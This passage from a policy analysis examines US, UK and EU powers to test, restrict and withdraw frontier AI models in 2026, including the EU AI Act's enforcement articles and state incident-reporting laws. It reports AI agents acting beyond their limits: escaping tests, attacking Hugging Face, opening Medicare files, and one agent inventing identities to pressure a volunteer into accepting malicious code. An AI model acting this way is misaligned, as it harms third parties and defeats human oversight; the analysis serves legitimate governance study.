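The administration can argue that a review that slowed only American open models might push users toward Chinese ones, since developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish capable open-weight models and would not submit them to the NSA. That argument would be stronger if the review were compulsory or regularly delayed launches. Because the programme is voluntary, officials could have invited developers of open-weight models to take part and let them decide.

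### GPT-6 Astra and the other flagships

Astra was among the first flagship models to launch after the agencies finished the framework, so it should have been an early test of the new procedure. The clearest statement about its testing came from Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, who told a parliamentary committee in September that his institute had tested Astra before its release.

The evidence that US agencies tested Astra is indirect. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official who told Politico that the government wanted to review American models before foreign partners received them, and who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If officials followed that policy with Astra, US agencies had the model before UK AISI did. But the official was not describing Astra specifically, and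 Kosiba had declined to discuss unreleased models a week before the launch. These statements don't show when testers received Astra, how long they had it, or whether OpenAI changed the terms of release in response to a government finding.

The informal review of GPT-5.6 left more public evidence because OpenAI acknowledged the government's request and the changes it made during the talks.

The framework could not have applied to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched on 24 July, eight days before the deadline. CAISI could have tested that model under its separate agreement with Anthropic. US officials could have tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, under either the framework or a CAISI agreement, because Google had signed such an agreement in May and had reviewed the draft framework. Neither fact shows that they tested Argon before the announcement or influenced its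 terms.

A technical report on Astra, like those the US and British institutes published in 2024, could have shown whether the framework was working without revealing the classified benchmark. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the reported instruction to stop publishing, and members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

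### The load of seven launches

Seven flagship launches took place between 9 June and 30 September. The table shows when the government would have had access to each model if every developer had offered the full 30 days and released it to partners and the public at the same time.

| Model | Launch | Hypothetical 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 May to 8 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June (preview) | 27 May to 25 June |
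| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 June to 23 July |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 2 to 31 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 August to 2 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 23 August to 21 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 31 August to 29 September |

Seven 30-day reviews add up to 210 days of reviewing. The launches fell within 114 days, so at this pace an average of just under two reviews (210 ÷ 114) would be running at any time.

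The workload would vary widely around this average. Testers would have had nothing to review in the last week of July, at least three models at once from 23 August to 2 September, and four on 31 August. If they instead spent the 30 days after each launch examining the released model, the load would again reach four on 30 September. An office with staff for two reviews at a time would fall behind in the weeks when most new models arrived.

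Some of the seven may have been routine updates of the kind David Sacks expected the programme to skip, and so not covered models. If only three had crossed the threshold, the average would fall to 0.8. On the other hand, the table covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it includes no time for checking jailbreak reports on models already in use.

### CAISI's budget, leadership and independence

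ABC News describes CAISI as "tiny". The Albanian news site 24 Ore, relaying the Associated Press in *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë*, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the pace of launches in the table, about 22 a year, CAISI would have roughly $450,000 to review each one, including salaries and computing, even if it spent its whole budget on reviews.

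By comparison, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, about three times what CAISI could spend on the entire review. CAISI therefore can't repeat a developer's testing and has to choose a few tests that the developer can't or won't run well, such as those that depend on secret knowledge of attack methods.

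Money matters less for some of this work. UK AISI's testers found their first jailbreak of Fable 5 within a few hours, so a small team of skilled people can discover a great deal. CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations also supports this, although many of them may have been much smaller than a 30-day review. But keeping skilled people requires stable leadership, and CAISI has had little. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director in November.

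The NSA has far more resources than CAISI, and NSA cyber specialists may do most of the testing under the August framework. CAISI's budget therefore understates what the government can do about cyberattacks. It is a better guide to what the government can do about biological and chemical dangers, which the framework doesn't cover.

Testing advanced models has also become riskier. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Testers now have to contain the models they are examining, which takes time and specialist staff that a small office may not have.

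Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Direct contact between testers and the White House could save hours in a response. In June, Amazon's warning went through several officials before anyone acted. But critics fear that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, which makes it harder to tell who is right.

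### Criticism of the classified process

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. The Federation, a Washington think tank, proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

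A second opinion would be useful. In 2025, CAISI's staff at first dismissed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that turned out to be serious, and another team might have noticed sooner. The Federation concedes that an additional assessor would require more time and money. Time may be harder to find than money, with a 30-day limit and several models to assess at once. The research centres could audit a sample of decisions afterwards, which would reveal systematic errors without delaying a launch.

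The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, who receive a covered model before their competitors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Publishing the criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect. It would also reveal very little sensitive information, because the criteria concern hospitals, banks and utilities, not a model's abilities.

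The threshold itself is harder to publish. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. For example, the government published limits on encryption key length and computer performance so companies could work out their duties. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability to tell developers whether to expect a review, with the detailed tests kept secret.

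Computing power would be easy to measure, but a screen based on it might flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Still, the screen would only be used to choose which models to examine more closely. With it, developers would know well before a launch to set aside time for testers, and the government would be less likely to learn about a dangerous model only after its release.

Cairncross makes the best case against fixed rules. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed. He wants a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly when something goes wrong. The history of testing supports part of his argument. The tests of 2024 were of little use for judging Mythos Preview, so a law that specified them would have needed rewriting within two years.

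But a law doesn't have to specify the tests. It could require developers to give access for 30 days, or allow officials to suspend a model briefly, and leave the technical details to the testers. Those provisions wouldn't become obsolete when a stronger model appeared. Cairncross's argument is also a weak defence of secrecy, since the agencies could revise a published framework as often as a secret one.

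The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI is exposing the limits of both current testing and US governance of new risks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older tests often check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked a flight, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. An agent that broke into the airline's website to book the right flight would pass such a test. Making the framework compulsory would give testers more models to examine but wouldn't fix this flaw.

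### The US-first request and British access

In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The London newspaper City AM also covered the request on 25 September in Koopman (2026), *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*.

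British officials played down the effect. A government spokesperson said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that UK AISI take a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

The request may explain why Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, but the company's stated reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". In his letter to the parliamentary committee, De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access but said UK AISI still tested some of the most capable models before their release, including Astra. Mythos 5.1 was therefore the only model UK AISI was known to have missed, but it was an important one, since earlier versions of Mythos had produced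 some of the institute's most alarming results.

American agencies have a reasonable case for going first. If a model can find flaws in federal networks, officials will want to repair them before more people can use it. But testing one after the other leaves the UK less time. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch and US agencies take 30 of those days, UK AISI has five. That might be enough to find a jailbreak, but hardly enough to test long attacks properly. The joint tests of 2024 avoided this problem.

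The United States would also lose if officials kept a larger and more experienced team of testers waiting, because the next serious flaw would be more likely to be found only after release.

The White House appears to have reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, noted that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. If the report is right, American companies are free to share their models with Britain but are not required to.

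UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or stop its release, so a developer could cut off its access at Washington's request without breaching any British law. Ofcom and the data-protection regulator can act against services that break general laws, but those powers do little to help a tester examine a model before its launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee to supervise the work, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

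Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on when they met officials again on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that their models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet by then.

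In an emergency, an outside auditor who already knows a company's systems could confirm a flaw in hours, while a government tester might need days to get access. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the announced commitments don't include a duty to warn the government. The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) had objected that AI safety claims relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had selected, and the accord adds more of these company-selected assessors.

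### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers to Trump and Susie Wiles. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models.

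Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so his report is due around the start of February 2027. His group will recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents "under existing authorities", according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The group formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

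In its boldest step so far, the force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models and fix them, and called this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no sanctions and did not say how compliance would be checked. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements eight days later, so the 9 October announcement appears to have been a strongly worded request.

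Anthropic's response to an incident with one of its test models shows what such a request can achieve. Between May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. Anthropic told the force that the activity had stopped. The company had good reason to cooperate, because the bug embarrassed it and earned it nothing. A demand to withdraw a profitable flagship model would be a harder test, and in June the company did not comply until it received a legal order.

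On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its limits without being told to. They include severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports and ways to shut an agent down quickly, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can punish unlawful conduct, but a case takes far too long to help officials restrict a dangerous model within days.

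None of these measures gives the government a new legal power to restrict a model. If a developer refused to withdraw a flagship model in December 2026, officials would still have to rely on an existing power, such as the export-control letter they used in June, with the same doubts about its legality. They would be better prepared in one respect, because Clayton is an obvious person to receive a warning and bring the agencies together.

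The administration may soon have to explain the framework to a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. From January, those committees will be able to subpoena the unclassified framework, which the White House has kept private since August.

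## From August 2026: the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has written into law much of what US officials had to improvise in June. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand information about a powerful AI model, test it, and ask its developer to take it off the EU market. These powers come from the AI Act and cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

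### Which models count as a systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US reporting requirement.

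That figure may soon be too low. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be covered. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider thresholds based on what a model can do.

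*Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its launch. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its developer has not notified it. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months and give new reasons to request a reassessment.

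Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights does not automatically exempt its developer from the EU rules. The US framework of August 2026, by contrast, excludes open-weight models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU rules apply immediately to models released from 2 August 2025, while developers of earlier models have until August 2027 to comply. All the flagship models of 2026 must therefore comply already.

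### What the Commission learns around a launch

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will assess a model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the launch. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that a model's training run will cross the threshold, and plans to launch it on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 15 March and, if it notifies on that day, confirm its framework by 12 April.

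The framework covers the developer's general approach. Signatories report each model's test results in a separate model report, which they must submit before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares these reports to the system cards developers already publish, and says the reports are due before or at release. It names four dangers every signatory has to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

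The AI Office may therefore receive the report too late to read before the launch, and it has no power to approve or refuse a model at that stage. The report is still useful two days after the launch because it gives officials a baseline for judging a newly reported flaw.

After the launch, signatories have to report serious incidents. The first report is due within a period that depends on the harm:

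| Harm | Deadline after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer must also watch the press and research papers for incidents, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must keep records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they notice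 an incident.

These deadlines apply when harm has happened or the developer reasonably suspects it has. A researcher who demonstrates a jailbreak without attacking anyone has probably not caused a serious incident, so the developer may have no duty to tell the Commission within days. Amazon's discovery in June would have been such a case.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Act still applies to Meta, but officials can't assume that its reports will arrive in the same form or on the same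 schedule as those of signatories.

### From questions to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The formal powers are set out in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act.

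**Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and it sets the deadline. The Act sets no minimum response time, so a deadline of a day or two looks possible in an emergency.

**Article 92** lets the AI Office test a model if the developer's answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states' governments are represented. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model.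 It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. CAISI and UK AISI can get access like this only if a developer agrees.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert requires a majority of the members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office can also investigate without an alert. It can appoint panel members directly as testers, which avoids a slow public call for experts.

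**Article 93** lets the Commission act on the results. It can ask a developer to comply with some of its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. Officials could read this as permission to seek a withdrawal before they finish testing, though a court might find it odd if the harsher measure needed less evidence.

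Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department in June also helped end that dispute, but no comparable procedure governed them.

Under **Article 101**, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Grounds for a fine include withholding access for an evaluation and ignoring a request to withdraw a model.

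Developers have several protections. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists Article 94 as covering procedural rights. That article applies a rule from EU product-safety law that gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority hears the company afterwards.

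### Interim measures

The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens a case that could end in a fine. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation expressly allows these measures to include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first assessment of the available evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

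To stop a model, however, the Commission needs an infringement, and a dangerous flaw is not always one. A developer may have tested its model thoroughly and built strong safeguards, and a clever researcher may still get past them. The Commission would then have to argue that the developer had failed in a specific duty, for example by ignoring a known weakness. The model report would help, since it records what the developer knew at launch.

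The legal basis of the interim power is also open to challenge. Article 93 provides for requests but not for interim orders. The Commission adopted the July regulation under two other provisions, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue that an order to shut down a model is neither. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by expressly granting a power to order interim measures. The Commission can answer that urgent powers are a normal part of enforcement and that the member states' committee supported the regulation. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

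### A timetable for a flaw found on the second day

Suppose a company launches a flagship model in Europe, and two days later a researcher shows that a jailbreak gets the model to plan attacks on hospital networks. The table compares the ordinary route through Articles 90 to 93 with an interim order.

| Step | Ordinary route | Interim order | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office receives the warning | 5 days, through a panel alert | 1 day, directly from the researcher | Estimate |
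| The AI Office consults the Board | 3 days | Skipped | Estimate; only evaluations require it |
| The developer answers questions | 14 days | 1 day | Estimate; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Testers confirm the flaw | 21 days | 3 days | Estimate |
| The developer responds to the planned measure | 14 days | Afterwards | Fixed in law: at least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| The Commission decides and the developer complies | 5 days | 3 days | Estimate |
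| Total | 62 days | 8 days | |

The ordinary route would take the model off the market about two months after launch, and the interim order would do so on the tenth day. Only 14 of the ordinary route's 62 days are a legal minimum. The rest depends on how fast officials and the developer work, and the estimates are generous to both. If the developer refused to withdraw the model, the process would take another 21 days for its written answer, and then the time needed to prepare a fine.

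The interim column shows three days of testing, on the assumption that staff start at once and use the public version of the model. Any customer can test that version, so staff would need Article 92 only to test the model without its safeguards.

A withdrawal within days is therefore legally possible, but only through a power that nobody is known to have used. A withdrawal would also not stop attackers elsewhere, and neither would the earlier national blocks.

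### The record since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler is closer to the companies that received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but did not name the recipients.

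The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 describes the replies from more than 30 companies as about safety, which seems to merge the two sets of questions. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, 48 days after the first letters.

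By then it was also dealing with the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents, which happened during testing.

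The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it also asked about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

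These questions came 74 days after the first requests. As of early December, no evaluation, restriction or fine under the new powers had become public. The Commission's questions so far concern general practices and past incidents, so they don't show how it would handle an urgent flaw. But they suggest that it would need to work faster to reach the table's fast column.

A shortage of staff is part of the problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI had about that many technical researchers when it had barely begun testing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring. They also worried that constant urgent deadlines left nobody in the office with time to follow frontier developments.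 Since then the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help warnings reach it sooner.

The Commission had also been slow to get access to the most capable cyber models. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber tools in May 2026, but that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to a model. The Commission could only ask for access then, but it can now demand it under Article 92. Anthropic might object that a model reserved for selected partners is not on the EU market. Nothing published since May shows that the Commission has tested a Mythos-class model.

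### Speed against fair procedure

Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could check those claims. Virkkunen has said that the EU's tools are sufficient and that enforcement always begins with requests for information, which investigations can follow.

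The US order in June was faster, but the government published no evidence for it, and it ended before a court could review it. An EU developer facing a withdrawal would learn the grounds and be able to answer them and go to court. In the Fable 5 case, 10 working days would have given Anthropic time to present its comparison with other models, and officials might have decided that a new classifier was enough.

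If the flaw were real, the same delay would be dangerous, because anyone with an account could obtain working attacks on hospitals for two months. A right to appeal would do little to protect the hospitals, or to help the developer if the judgment came years later.

Interim orders let the Commission avoid this choice, because it can stop the model first and hear the developer soon afterwards. This only works if the Commission sets an end date and tests the model quickly, and the July regulation requires neither for interim measures. An order that stayed in force while 36 people worked through a backlog would be open to the same criticism as the American order.

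## 2025 to 2027: incident deadlines and shutdown powers in US laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. They require developers to publish safety information when releasing a frontier model and to report serious incidents within days. No US state has given an office a power like the European Commission's to withdraw a model. In Congress, one bill introduced in summer 2026 would add a federal reporting deadline, and another would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

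### Three state laws on one template

California acted first, passing SB 53 in 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three laws as using the same core template. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

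The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat almost word for word the key definitions in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the general threshold in the 2023 federal reporting duty. They place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

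Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed model. It describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and gives the public a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside testers. A system card containing this information is enough. No official has to approve the report, so it can't delay a launch.

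The laws define deployment as making a model available to any third party for use, so a limited release also counts. They exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. California's law therefore probably required OpenAI to publish its report on GPT-5.6 when the preview for about 20 partners began, but not when CAISI received the model for testing.

The laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

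- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

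A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Three of the four definitions require actual harm. Someone could steal a model's weights without triggering any of these deadlines if nobody had yet been hurt. The EU code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report such a theft. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates without attacking anyone is also not a critical safety incident.

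| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
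| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a model over its safety | None | None | None |

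Under the "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois, the reporting period can begin while a developer is still investigating an incident. Under California's wording, the developer could argue that it had not discovered the incident until its engineers finished investigating.

None of the offices that receive incident reports can order a developer to withdraw a model. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report don't apply to them. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

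New York and Illinois come closest to giving regulators the power to stop a model. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a regulator could hardly reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

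The filing does help officials prepare before an incident, because each large developer must name three contact people to handle inquiries from the state office and other government bodies. All three states must also let the public, including worried researchers, report incidents, although the offices may choose not to review these reports. Officials can pass reports to the federal government.

Illinois will also require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors will check whether the developer follows its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. The audits could improve a developer's readiness, but an annual audit is too slow to verify a flaw found the day after launch.

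### Two incidents measured against the deadlines

Two incidents from summer 2026 show that a reporting deadline can do little when the developer doesn't know what its own systems have done. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until 20 July. The attack came from internal testing and involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

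In the other case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

If all three state laws had been in force and the Hugging Face attack had qualified as a critical safety incident, deadlines counted from 20 July would have required OpenAI to report to New York and Illinois by 23 July and to California by 4 August. Officials could have received the first report 12 days after the attack began and the last one 24 days after. A 72-hour deadline counted from the start of the attack would have expired on 14 July, six days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

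The delay was longer in the Medicare case. OpenAI discovered the agent's access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened. By 10 September, OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline regardless of which day in August it learned of the access. It would have been within California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned on or after 26 August. Telling Australia would not have satisfied any of the state laws, and none of them requires a developer to inform the victim.

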